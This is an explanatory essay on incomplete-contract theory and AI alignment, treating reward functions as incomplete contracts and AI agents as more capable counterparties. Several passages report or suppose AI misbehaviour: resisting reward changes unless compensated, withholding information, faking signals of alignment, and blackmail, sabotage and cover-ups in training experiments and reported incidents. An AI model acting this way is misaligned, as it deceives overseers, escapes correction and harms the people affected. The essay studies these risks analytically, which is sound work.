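# Incomplete contracts between humans and far more capable AI counterparties

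## What is an incomplete contract, and what changes when the other side is far more capable?

An incomplete contract is an agreement that leaves out, or covers vaguely or wrongly, some situation that matters to the people who signed it. Nearly every real contract is incomplete. The standard economic models assume that both sides can see what they left out once it starts to matter. An AI that foresees situations the human has never imagined would break that assumption, because it could choose which of those situations to mention. When both parties are human, courts and customs supply many of the missing terms. It is unclear whether they can still do so when one drafter is far better than the other, or whether the contract will just favor the better drafter.

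*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a one-sentence contract in which the seller will deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and the buyer will pay $200. The contract makes no exception for a hurricane that wipes out the crop on Monday, or for peas that arrive rotten. Read literally, it obliges the seller to deliver peas that no longer exist, or the buyer to pay for peas nobody can eat. The hurricane and the rot are contingencies, meaning events or states of affairs that affect what the contract is worth to a party. A gap is a situation that the contract does not settle, or settles in a way the parties would not have chosen. The hurricane is therefore a gap, even though the literal terms settle what the seller owes.

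A complete contingent contract, by contrast, is an enforceable agreement that states what each party must do in every possible situation. For the peas, it would need clauses on hurricanes, blight, rot, a broken-down truck, a bank failure and endless other events. Nobody writes such contracts, but economists long reasoned as if people did. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) recalls that the formal literature dealt only with complete contracts until he and Sanford Grossman took up incomplete ones in 1983.

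Hidden behaviour is a separate problem from gaps, and a complete contract may still have to deal with it. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives an example in which an agent picks one of three actions that the principal, who pays the agent, cannot observe. The three possible outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 7 to the principal, who does best by paying the agent 3 if the outcome worth 7 occurs and nothing otherwise. The principal never learns what the agent did, but everyone knows from the start that one of the three outcomes will occur. A gap would be a fourth outcome missing from the list, and adjusting the three payments could not fix that.

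### Why contracts have gaps

Contracts often have gaps because nobody thought of the contingency. People have limited time and imagination, which economists call bounded rationality. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) gives the example of the Ever Given, the container ship that got wedged in the Suez Canal, and the more ordinary example of failing to anticipate a storm. Thinking and drafting also cost money, so parties leave out contingencies they could have listed when the expected loss from a gap is smaller than the lawyer's bill. A pea buyer with $200 at stake, for example, will not pay for an hour of legal advice about hurricanes.

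Other gaps come from the limits of whoever enforces the contract. A fact is verifiable if a party can prove it to a court or other enforcer at reasonable cost. Both sides may know that the seller left the peas in the sun, but if the buyer can't prove it, a clause about it does little to protect the buyer. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that parties may leave out even provable terms, because a more complex contract brings more disputes and more chances for a court to err.

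Sometimes parties could write a complete contract but would be unwise to do so. If they expect to know more next year, they may write a short contract now and plan to renegotiate, or they may use a phrase like "reasonable efforts" to leave a point to a judge, who will have facts they don't yet have. Arbel and Hoffman report an influential account on which such broad standards are so easy to write that true gaps should be rare, and the typical "gap" is a deliberate delegation to the courts. Parties also leave a point vague when they disagree about it and don't want to put in the effort to settle it before they sign. The standard example is the "material adverse change" clause in company takeovers.

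A contract may also be incomplete because the party that knows more keeps quiet. A seller who knows that the local crop often fails may not propose a clause on crop failure, because the proposal would alert the buyer, who would then offer less. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list two further strategic motives. Parties may refrain from searching for contingencies because each side would waste effort looking for events that would let it take money from the other. They may also leave out a term they could easily have written because enforcing it would distort behaviour on some other matter that no contract can cover.

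When one side becomes much more capable, these causes of incompleteness change in different ways. Bounded rationality limits the AI less, but it limits the human as much as before. Drafting takes almost no effort, but reading still does, at least for a human without an equally good AI of their own, so a contract may grow longer without the human understanding any more of it. Verifiability hardly changes, because however capable the seller is, the judge did not see the peas sitting in the sun. Strategic silence gets worse, because the better-informed party now has more to withhold.

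Arbel and Hoffman group together the cases where "one or both sides simply did not think about the contingency". With an AI counterparty, the cases where only one side failed to think of it must be separated from those where both did. If neither side thought of a hurricane, a court can ask what the two would have agreed. If the seller thought of it and the buyer did not, the seller chose to leave it out of the contract. This is asymmetric awareness, where one party can conceive of contingencies that the other has not thought of at all. It puts the buyer at a greater disadvantage than ordinary unequal information does. A buyer who knows that crops fail, but not how often, can ask about the risk or insist on a lower price, while a buyer who has never thought of crop failure doesn't know to do either.

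### What happens after signing

Gaps in a contract do the most damage when one party can no longer walk away. Hart gives the example of a power plant that locates next to a coal mine to burn its coal. The two sign a long contract, but coal can contain so many impurities that they cannot specify in advance what "pure" will mean. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal costs the mine less to produce and the plant more to burn, and the contract may well permit it. The plant can ask to renegotiate, which means changing the terms by agreement after signing. The mine can then demand a high price, because hauling coal from anywhere else would be very expensive. Economists call this hold-up, which means using the other party's dependence after signing to extract better terms. The mine's owner can do this because it has the residual control right, the right to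 decide whatever the contract leaves open.

Two of the theory's assumptions matter here. The first is that both parties can see what the contract left out when they renegotiate. The second is that the plant, although it cannot list the impurities in advance, foresees that it will be at the mine's mercy, so it may protect itself, for instance by building at an equal distance from several mines. This second assumption requires only a vague but correct fear of dependence, which a human dealing with a far more capable AI could have without being able to name a single gap in the contract. The protection fails if the human does not notice becoming dependent.

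The law reduces some of these problems through gap filling, in which a court or other third party supplies a missing term. A default rule applies where the contract doesn't address an issue, and the parties may replace it, whereas a mandatory rule applies whatever they write. An implied term is an unwritten obligation that becomes part of a contract through law or custom. In *The Moorcock*, an 1889 English case about the hire of a wharf, the court inferred a duty to take reasonable care that the berth was safe, because the deal would have been unworkable without it. Under a later English test, the court imagines an officious bystander suggesting the term during the negotiations, and implies it if both parties would have answered "Oh, of course!" In the United States, the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of the case law, calls for a term "reasonable in the circumstances"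 where the parties have omitted an essential one.

Both devices look weaker against a party that can draft terms without effort. It can replace the default rules every time, in a clause the other side may never read. And the bystander's question works only if both parties would have given the same answer, but a party that saw the gap and liked it would have answered differently.

Many agreements never go to court. In a relational contract, the parties keep their word because the future of the relationship is worth more to them than what they would gain by breaking it. The pea seller sends good peas because he hopes to sell more next month.

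### Three ways an AI can be the other side

An AI can act as the agent of a company, which is the legal party to the contract. A customer might haggle with a retailer's software or accept terms that a bank's model drafted, and if something goes wrong, the customer sues the retailer or the bank. Dütting and colleagues describe a growing ecosystem of AI models that act for their users and deal with other AI agents, though the theory they survey is about hidden effort, not gaps in contracts. Most of the legal and practical questions arise in this case: whether a party may profit from a gap that only it saw, how a judge works out a missing term, and which clauses protect the side that foresees less. The closest precedent is the record of unequal drafting among humans, and the most direct evidence comes from experiments on whether AI agents keep their agreements.

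An AI might also be a party in its own name, able to own what it earns and bound by what it promises, though under present law this is hypothetical. Arbel and Hoffman cite James Toomey, who argues that AI agents cannot intend to conclude a contract, any more than a cloud that happens to spell out a sentence intends to communicate. Whether the law should change depends partly on what a court could take from an AI that broke its promises. The economic models of asymmetric awareness apply to this case as much as to the company's agent, because they do not depend on whether the more aware party is a person, a firm or a machine.

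The remaining case is a contract only by analogy. Developers train an AI system on an objective, for example a reward function that assigns a score to every action in every situation, and this objective partly guides the system's behavior as written terms guide a human employee's. Reward misspecification is a difference between the objective an AI was trained on and what people wanted, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat it as the counterpart of a contractual gap. This is the case that mainly raises the questions of how far the analogy holds and whether social norms can supply what the objective leaves out.

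In practice the cases can overlap. A bank's negotiating agent is trained on an objective set by a developer, and it bargains over real contracts with customers. A gap in the objective may lead the agent to take unfair advantage of a customer, which nobody at the bank intended.

### What "far more capable" means

A far more capable AI has four advantages over its human counterparty. It foresees more contingencies before signing. It drafts with almost no effort, so it can cover every contingency it cares about and leave out the others. It remembers every clause for as long as the contract runs, including how clause 12 affects clause 140. And when a dispute arises, it argues better about what the words mean. Together these advantages amount to superior foresight in a broad sense. A company with a good legal department already has a modest version of it when dealing with a consumer.

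Superior power, the ability to defy enforcement, is a different problem. Suppose there are two AI pea sellers. The first has modelled the weather and slipped in a clause under which the buyer forfeits the deposit if "regional conditions" prevent delivery. The hurricane comes, the buyer sues, and the court enforces the clause, so the seller keeps the deposit. The second seller has no special knowledge of the weather and loses in court, but keeps the deposit because no bailiff can reach it. Better rules on missing terms might help the first buyer but not the second, who has already won in court and cannot collect.

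Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call an AI weakly strategic if its objective merely diverges from what people value, so that each side does well by its own measure at the other's expense. They call it strongly strategic if it could rewrite its own reward function, alter its hardware or manipulate people, in which case the main problem is no longer what the contract left out. They also borrow a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the ability to put the decision into effect. A court could keep formal authority over an AI's contracts but lose real authority, either because it cannot make the AI comply, which is a problem of power, or because it no longer understands the transaction well enough to know what to order, which is a problem of foresight. Arguing well before a judge falls under foresight and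 manipulating the judge under power, but if a system were very persuasive, it could be hard to say which had happened.

One measure of AI capability that researchers often cite is the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation group METR, defines a model's 50% horizon as the length of task, measured by the time human experts need, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizons were about an hour. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis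 of METR's method, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. It also found that a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the spread between individuals, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that also applied to the newer tasks, the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

These are largely software tasks, and a model that can do three days of programming may not be good at imagining what could go wrong with a delivery of peas. The evidence on contracts is mixed. When Arbel and Hoffman hid a negotiated term from real contracts and asked readers to predict it, language models succeeded 88% of the time, against 59% for lawyers and 55% for lay readers. But the parties had written those terms, and recovering one is easier than noticing a contingency that nobody wrote down. *Evaluating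 Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that current AI agents, when bargaining, left out contingencies they could have expressed and got less value from their contracts than a simple rule of thumb for making concessions. The idea of a counterparty that foresees far more than the human is, for now, an extrapolation from the general trend in capability.

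## In what sense is AI alignment an incomplete contract?

An AI's reward function resembles an incomplete contract because it should score every action correctly in every situation, but in practice it does so only in the situations its designer had in mind. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of an AI system that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing video game. OpenAI rewarded the system for the points it earned, which seemed a fair measure of how well it was racing. The system learned to circle targets that gave points, and it never finished the race.

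A perfect reward function for an AI would be like a complete contingent contract for a human employee. Under either one, the most rewarded action in every circumstance would be the one the designer or employer wanted. Economists accept that nobody can write such a contract, so they study which incomplete contract works best. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI designers to take the same approach to reward functions. They call reward misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and support this claim by matching the causes of gaps in contracts with causes of errors in rewards.

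| Why contracts are incomplete | Why rewards are misspecified | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every contingency | Designers overlook side effects | A robot that moves boxes breaks a vase in its path |
| Thinking and drafting are costly | Engineering is costly | A designer decides not to program for rare events |
| A court cannot verify some facts | No known method can teach some rewards | Courtesy to other drivers is hard to score |
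| The parties plan to renegotiate | Designers plan to revise the reward | A company releases a system now and corrects it later |
| The parties leave a point to a judge | Designers leave a point to a third party | People consult an outside body when a hard case comes up |
| One party stays silent for advantage | The designer or the AI withholds information | A robot hides facts that might lead people to change its reward |

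The parallel is closest for foresight and cost, since designers, like lawyers, have limited imaginations and budgets. It is looser for verification, because a contract clause about peas left in the sun fails when nobody can prove a breach, while the difficulty in rewarding courteous driving is that nobody knows how to turn courtesy into a score that a learning algorithm can use.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that strategic silence is the weakest match, because designers don't bargain with a machine over its rewards. They instead offer cases where one side withholds information on purpose. Designers sometimes hide from a neural network which of two environments its training data came from, because the network then copes better with the less familiar one. A much more advanced robot might itself hide information if it predicted that people would otherwise rewrite its reward.

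If errors in the reward are unavoidable, the designer can't just patch them one at a time and has to ask which incomplete reward does the least harm. The economics of ownership offers one answer. When a manager's unwritten decisions matter most to a firm's profit, the best arrangement may be to sell the manager the firm, so that the manager bears the cost of every bad decision, including those no contract covers. For an AI, the equivalent is a reward based on the whole enterprise and not just the task. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system for tagging photographs on a social network might also be rewarded for the network's size, advertising revenue and staff retention, and penalized for bad press. Wider measures like these would probably have reflected the offence caused when Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas. But advertising revenue is also an incomplete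 measure, because a company can make money from things that harm its users.

### How an AI comes to have interests of its own

Contract theory assumes that the agent arrives with its own interests and needs a reason to serve the principal. An AI has no interests before training, and its designers are trying to give it theirs. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that it can still be treated as a separate party, because it acts on the reward as stated rather than as intended. Once the two differ and training has begun, the AI is weakly strategic in their sense, as the circling boat was. Strongly strategic systems, which could rewrite their rewards or manipulate people, are so far mostly theoretical.

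For weakly strategic systems, the most useful borrowed result concerns work that is only partly measurable. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that it can be better to weaken the incentive on a measurable task than to let it draw effort away from tasks nobody can measure. Suppose a teacher works 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and is equally happy teaching test practice or creative problem-solving. The school asks for an even split, and the teacher complies. Then the school adds a bonus for test scores. The teacher now earns more for each hour moved to test practice and doesn't mind the switch, so even a tiny bonus is enough to move all 40 hours. If the pupils need both kinds of teaching, the school was better off without the bonus. Most teachers also care about their pupils, so in practice the shift would be partial and a small bonus might be worth paying.

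An AI designer faces this problem whenever what looks like one task is really several. An instruction to get coffee also implies not injuring anybody in the break room. A self-driving car should arrive quickly and let other drivers merge, but speed is easier to reward than courtesy. If the reward for speed is very strong and the reward for courtesy is weak and unreliable, the car will rarely give way. The designer may therefore do better with a weaker reward for speed than the best one available, or with none. This goes against the habit of improving whatever one can measure, and it means engineers can't perfect each part of the reward separately and then add the parts up.

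The result applies more narrowly to a car's software than to a teacher. A teacher's tasks compete because the teacher's hours are limited. The software does not get tired, so its tasks compete only where the actions themselves conflict, as when giving way delays the car by ten seconds. Where they don't conflict, a stronger reward for the measurable task does no harm.

For strongly strategic systems, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on the theory of renegotiation. If an employer realizes midway through a contract that it specified the wrong work, the worker can insist on the original terms, so the employer must pay for a change. The price depends on what the worker would get under the original contract. An AI that could block changes to its reward would be in a similar position. Suppose it expects to score 100 by its original reward function if it keeps that function, but only 60 by the same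 measure if its designers replace the function. It would have no reason to cooperate unless it received something worth 40 in return, so the designers might have to "buy out" the AI from the objective they gave it.

Compensating such an AI for a change to its reward would be awkward because it values only its original objective, which the designers now know to be wrong. Compensating the boat, for example, would mean letting it go round the targets some more. The original reward also affects what the AI does before the change, since it gains by increasing the compensation needed to change it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield advise designers to anticipate this compensation when they write the first reward. They report that earlier researchers were not optimistic about building a powerful system that neither resists nor manipulates such changes. A more hopeful approach is to build an AI that is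 uncertain about its own reward and treats a human correction as information about it. Such an AI would lose nothing by its own standards when people intervene, but the results that support this hold only under stated theoretical conditions.

People would also like to know, before any dispute, how far the AI's objective has drifted from theirs. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield adapt Michael Spence's model of the job market, in which able workers reveal themselves by getting an education that less able workers find too costly. Human intervention interferes more with a badly aligned AI's objective than with a well aligned one's, because the human's choice is further from what the AI would have chosen. Willingness to ask for human input might therefore be a sign of good alignment. But they note that a clever system could fake this sign by asking often about matters on which it already agrees with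 people, and never about the rest.

### The boxes and the vase

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's argument centres on an example from a 2016 AI safety paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, but when it starts work, a vase of water is in its path. Its reward counts only boxes, so it goes straight through the vase. A designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but that wouldn't protect a lamp placed there later. A penalty for changing anything in the room would protect the lamp, but it would also penalise moving the boxes.

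Now suppose a person does the job under a contract that pays for each box and does not mention vases. There was no vase in the room when she signed, but when one is later in her way, she walks around it because she understands the contract to contain an implied term against breaking things. If she breaks the vase, her employer may charge her for it or fire her. She may lose other jobs if other employers hear about it, people may criticize her, and she may feel guilty or incompetent.

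Knowing the rule against breaking vases would not be enough for her. If she can't move all the boxes in time without knocking the vase over, the right answer is less clear. If the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, nobody cares about the vase. If the vase is sacred, and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery, the answer may change again. She relies on her ability to work out which actions the people around her would condemn. When she can't tell, she can ask a lawyer or, in the end, a court.

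Both parties rely on this ability when they sign. The employer can hire her without listing every fragile object because he expects her to work out the rest. She can accept a vague contract because she expects nobody to read unreasonable duties into it, such as finishing the job after the employer has locked her out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think it is rational to sign an incomplete contract only because of this shared background.

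To behave as the mover does, a robot would need to predict whether the community would judge an action wrongful in its context, and that prediction would have to count against the action. One simple way to write this, though they give no formula, is to have the robot choose the action *a* in situation *s* that maximizes

R(s, a) − λ · W(s, a)

where R is the designer's reward, W is the predicted condemnation and λ is the weight it carries. The two requirements are separate, since a robot with an excellent W and a λ of zero would know exactly how angry everyone was going to be and break the vase anyway. People acquire something like λ in childhood. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite research in which very young children spontaneously criticized others for breaking the arbitrary rules of a game they had just learned. They also cite Adam Smith's idea that people judge their own conduct as an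 "impartial spectator" would.

They then conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will have to draw on norms from outside the reward function. In their view, the machine would have to learn to read a community's norms, whatever those are, because writing them into it is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They distinguish this from learning what individuals prefer, which was already an active field. Norms are patterns in how a group behaves, and they can differ from what any one member would like.

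No proof or experiment supports the conjecture. It rests on the observations that human contracts work this way and that listing every case does not work. A sceptic could say that a robot with a good model of its owner's preferences would also spare the vase, since the owner would mind losing it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield answer that preferences are partly a product of norms, because people consider how others will respond when they make choices. That seems right for many cases, but it doesn't show that a robot has to learn the norms separately. The conjecture is more convincing where the owner would not mind the loss but other people would, for instance if the vase belongs to a neighbour.

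### Where the analogy breaks down

A contract requires two parties to agree, but nobody asks an AI whether it accepts its reward function. This makes gaps easier to fill in one respect, because only what people wanted counts, whereas a court must also consider the other party to the contract, who may have wanted the gap. Deciding which people count is hard, because Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield include the designer, the user and anyone else affected, who may want different things.

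Penalties are a more serious difference. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that fines, dismissal and exclusion from future business "seem difficult to transpose to the AI context". They hope that internal penalties, the machine's version of guilt, can take their place. But a human mover who feels no guilt may still walk round the vase for fear of losing her job. The robot has only what its designers trained into it, using the same imperfect methods that left the gap in the first place, and the 2018 proposal includes no outside enforcement in case that training fails.

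Contracts and reward functions also differ in how their terms reach the agent. The mover reads her contract before she starts, while a system trained by reinforcement does not read its reward function; its behaviour changes according to the scores its attempts receive. It can go wrong even if every score is correct, because many different habits would have earned the same scores in training. People can misread a well-drafted contract too, but they can discuss what it means before work begins. The 2018 framework mostly concerns errors in the reward itself and offers designers less guidance on what a system learns from a good reward.

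### How researchers took up the idea in 2025

Stańczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, applied the contract analogy to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Gillian Hadfield is one of the co-authors, so this is partly an extension of her own argument. They define a contract as a pair (*a*, *r*), where *a* is the model's action and *r* is a function that gives a score to each response to a prompt. In the boat race an engineer chose the reward by hand. Developers of chatbots usually estimate *r* from people's choices between pairs of responses, on the assumption that

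P(person prefers y₁ to y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two responses. A response that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time. The developers look for the scores that best fit the choices people actually made, and then train the model to score well.

This spares developers from writing down what a good answer is, but gaps remain. People can compare only a finite number of responses, so the scores for everything else are extrapolations. If longer answers tend to score higher, the model learns to be long-winded. Even a term that developers do write down, such as "no harmful bias", leaves open what counts as harmful, much as "reasonable efforts" in a commercial contract leaves open what counts as reasonable.

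Stańczak and colleagues would fill the gaps using social norms, economic ideas about sharing benefits among groups, and contract-like devices such as outside documentation and written principles for the model. They also want the people affected to have a say in the objectives. They deliberately leave out how to implement any of this, so their paper proposes a research programme rather than testing the idea. Their formal model's account of consent is also strained. It treats a user's prompt as a contract offer and the model's failure to converge on the desired output as a rejection, though most people would call that a training failure rather than a refusal.

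Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, reached a similar position from agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. Suppose you tell an assistant to send a document overnight for up to $100, without naming a courier. The law gives the assistant implied authority to do whatever they reasonably understand the task to require, so they can use a $95 courier even if the post office charges $75, provided there is a good reason to expect trouble with the post. An assistant who spends $150 may have to pay back the extra $50. Riedl and Desai observe that software agents face no such liability, so this penalty does not back up their unwritten duty.

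Riedl and Desai also describe a problem that does not arise when the only parties are a robot and its designer. A shopping agent looks for an item under $500, finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys the more expensive one because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The user's instruction permitted the purchase. A human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty, which exists because no principal can spell out every wish. They argue that the usual alignment training goals of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness don't cover this. The company running the agent profits from the gap, so not everyone would want to close it.

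### What training experiments suggest about cases and principles

If designers can't list every case, they might train a model on general principles and let it work out the rest. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) compared approaches of this kind at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The tests placed a model in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

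The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of very similar dilemmas in which the AI always behaved well. Misbehaviour fell only to 15%. They then used transcripts in which the AI also explained the ethical reasons for its choice, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this material, about 85 million tokens (words or pieces of words), the rate fell to about 1%. Adding the reasons was like adding a statement of purpose to a contract that had only a long list of clauses for particular contingencies. Such a statement helps a reader with cases that the clauses miss.

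Another set of training texts, in which the AI advised a user facing a dilemma rather than facing one itself, did as well with only 3 million tokens. The model trained on them also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour than the models trained on look-alike dilemmas. This is the strongest evidence in the study that the training generalised.

The advice was itself a collection of cases, so this isn't evidence that principles can replace cases. The quality of the reasoning in those cases seems to have been what mattered. In the last step of preparing the texts, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document on how Claude should act and why. When the researchers skipped that step, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well,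 which cut its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that principles and demonstrations work best together. They caution that their tests cover a limited set of situations, that they used mainly small and mid-sized models, and that they don't fully understand why the methods work.

They also think that when a model faces an unfamiliar situation that its training left open, it falls back on the text it first learned from, which includes plenty of science fiction about treacherous machines. Consistent with this, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A court would fill a gap in a contract with a reasonable term, but a model may fill a gap in its training with behavior it learned from fiction.

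In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents discussing a "Model Spec", a written account of how a model should behave. They found that two models with identical later training could adopt different values, depending on which Spec the documents had described. This finding is close to the claim that a contract takes much of its meaning from outside its text. However, the outside source here was a document that the researchers chose and a developer can rewrite, whereas the mover's employer cannot rewrite her community's norms. The experiments therefore support the idea that a reward needs to be supplemented by something outside it, but they do not show that this has to be a community's norms.

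Removing bad examples from the training data may not remove an unwanted trait. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied such traits in a version of Google's Gemini, including blackmail in a contrived test scenario. A model often learns from responses written by another model, its "teacher". For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the responses removed the blackmail, but deleting the same prompts did not. The trait had spread through examples that did not obviously contain it. This has no real counterpart in a contract, where striking out a clause removes it.

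Work on specific failures can still generalize. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods against ten problems, such as deception and flattery of the user. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But people had already named all ten problems and learned to measure them. In contract terms, they were foreseen contingencies, so the result is little evidence about unforeseen ones.

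*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), a later account from Anthropic, is less encouraging. Lindsey reported in December that Claude and other AI systems had carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and had tried to cover up disallowed actions. These incidents are compatible with the May results, which came from a few kinds of test on older models, but they make it harder to treat those results as a general solution. Lindsey also reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The reasons in the May experiments were explanations addressed to the user, not the model's private thinking. A developer can check that a model gives good reasons, but it is much harder to verify that those reasons govern what the model does in a new situation, and it gets harder as more of the reasoning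 goes unwritten. Lindsey's team is now working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

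## What happens when only one side can see the gaps?

A human who can't see the gaps in a contract may still get a fair deal, because the price can allow for problems that nobody has named. This works only if the human's estimate of what those problems will cost is roughly right. The clearest model of this is in Tirole's *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (2008), where the parties "are unaware, but aware that they are unaware", which is a fair description of a person signing a contract with a far more capable AI.

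### How a price can allow for an unseen gap

Suppose a shop owner buys a bookkeeping program. Buyer and seller can both describe a standard design, which Tirole calls A. It costs the seller c to produce and is worth v to the buyer if it suits the shop. With probability ρ it does not suit the shop, perhaps because of a tax rule the buyer has never thought about, and then it is worth only v − Δ. A different design, A′, would be worth the full v and would also cost c, but neither side can describe it at the outset. Before they sign, either side can spend time looking for it or pay lawyers to look. If neither finds it, or the one who finds it says nothing, they sign for A. The seller delivers A, the buyer discovers whether it suits the shop, and if it does not, they renegotiate. Turning A into A′ then requires the seller's help and costs the seller a, which is less than Δ.

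The repair produces a gain of Δ − a, which the two sides must divide. Tirole gives them fixed bargaining shares, β for the buyer and σ for the seller, which add up to 1. The seller's share of the gain is the hold-up:

h = σ(Δ − a)

The buyer also has to cover the repair itself, so a gap costs the buyer a + h in all.

A buyer who expects this will want a lower price. How much lower depends on the chance that a gap remains after the buyer has looked and found nothing. If a search uncovers a real gap with probability b, that chance is

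ρ̂ = ρ(1 − b) / (1 − ρb)

If ρ is 0.2, a search that would find half of all gaps but finds none reduces the chance of a gap to about 0.11. For a buyer who cannot search, b is zero and ρ̂ equals ρ.

When they sign for A, the two sides expect a joint gain of v − c − ρ̂a, and the seller's bargaining power entitles it to a fraction σ of that. But the seller also expects to collect ρ̂h later on, so the price only has to supply the rest:

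p = c + σ(v − c − ρ̂a) − ρ̂h = c + σ(v − c − ρ̂Δ)

If there were no risk of a gap, the price would be c + σ(v − c). The difference, σρ̂Δ, is the hold-up discount.

Suppose the seller is an AI that sees every gap and the buyer is a human who cannot search for them. Let v = 100, c = 60, ρ = 0.2, Δ = 30 and a = 5, with equal bargaining shares. The hold-up is 12.5, and the price is 77 instead of 80.

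| What happens | Human gets | AI seller gets |
|---|---|---|
| A suits the shop | 23 | 17 |
| A does not suit the shop, and the seller kept silent | 5.5 | 29.5 |
| A would not have suited the shop, and the seller said so before signing | 20 | 20 |
| Average if the seller always keeps silent | 19.5 | 19.5 |

An unlucky human does badly, but on average the human gets as much as the seller. If the AI always spoke up, each side would average 20, so its silence lowers the human's average by only 0.5, which is half the expected cost of repairs. A seller that had not seen the gap would also have earned 29.5, because the fault comes to light after delivery either way. So in this version of the model, the human does no worse with an AI that sees the gap than with a seller as ignorant as the human.

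### Why the seller stays silent

A seller who sees the gap earns σ(v − c) by naming it, and p − c + h by keeping quiet. Silence pays at least as well whenever the hold-up is at least as large as the discount already built into the price, which simplifies to

Δ − a ≥ ρ̂Δ

In the example, this comparison is between 25 and 6, so the seller keeps quiet. It would speak up only if the repair cost more than 24 of the 30 at stake, because its share of the repair bill would then be too large.

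The seller might prefer to sell what it knows, but Tirole argues that describing A′ gives the knowledge away. He calls the description an "eye-opener", because anyone who hears it also learns that A′ is the design the buyer needs. The economist Kenneth Arrow described the same problem with selling a trade secret, which the customer cannot judge before hearing it and has no need to pay for afterwards. If both sides knew from the start that A and A′ existed, they could agree on a payment for proof that A′ was the right one. Here the buyer cannot write that contract, because it would have to mention a design the buyer doesn't know exists.

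If the human could search, finding a real gap would raise the human's payoff from 5.5 to 20. Only 5 of that 14.5 gain is a true saving, from avoiding the repair. The other 9.5 is a transfer from the seller. A buyer will therefore spend more on searching than the search is worth to the two of them together, and Tirole concludes that contracts can be too complete as well as too incomplete. This excess occurs under the same condition that keeps the seller silent. If repairs cost nothing, searching still benefits the buyer but is a waste for the two together. Searching is worth much more to the human before signing than after. Finding the gap after signing but before production would save the human only 2.5, half of the repair cost, because the seller can by then insist on its hold-up.

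A buyer also gains when the seller underestimates their ability to find gaps. A more capable buyer finds more gaps, but a seller who knows the buyer is capable will offer a smaller discount, since such a buyer has probably checked A if they still want it. If the AI thought the human could find half of all gaps, it would charge about 78.3 instead of 77. The human does best by having that ability and still being charged 77. They can achieve this by quietly having another AI read the draft, at least until the seller's AI notices that their questions have improved.

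In Tirole's account, sellers have little reason to search for faults that hurt the buyer, because they would sell A whether or not they found one. They look for bad news about their own costs and for good news that would justify a higher price. A seller for whom foresight took almost no effort would not have to choose among these and would see them all, including the faults that hurt the buyer.

The even split also depends on the human having some bargaining power. Tirole finds that when the buyer's share β falls below a certain level, negotiations sometimes break down even though both sides would gain from a deal. This could well happen if an AI seller posts its terms and does not haggle.

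### When the human misjudges the gap

Tirole assumes that both sides know the true values of ρ and Δ. A human who has never imagined the tax rule may have no sensible way to estimate either. To extend his example, suppose the human prices the contract as though ρ were 0.05 and Δ were 10, when they are actually 0.5 and 80. The AI knows the true values but goes along with the human's estimates while they settle the price.

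The price is then 79.75, a discount of only 0.25. Half the time A suits the shop and the human gains 20.25. Otherwise the hold-up is 37.5 and the human loses 22.25. The human averages −1 and would have done better without the deal, while the seller averages 38.5. With the right estimates, the price would have been 60 and each side would have averaged 18.75.

If ρ′ and Δ′ are the human's guesses, the human's average works out as

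β(v − c − ρa) − σ(ρΔ − ρ′Δ′)

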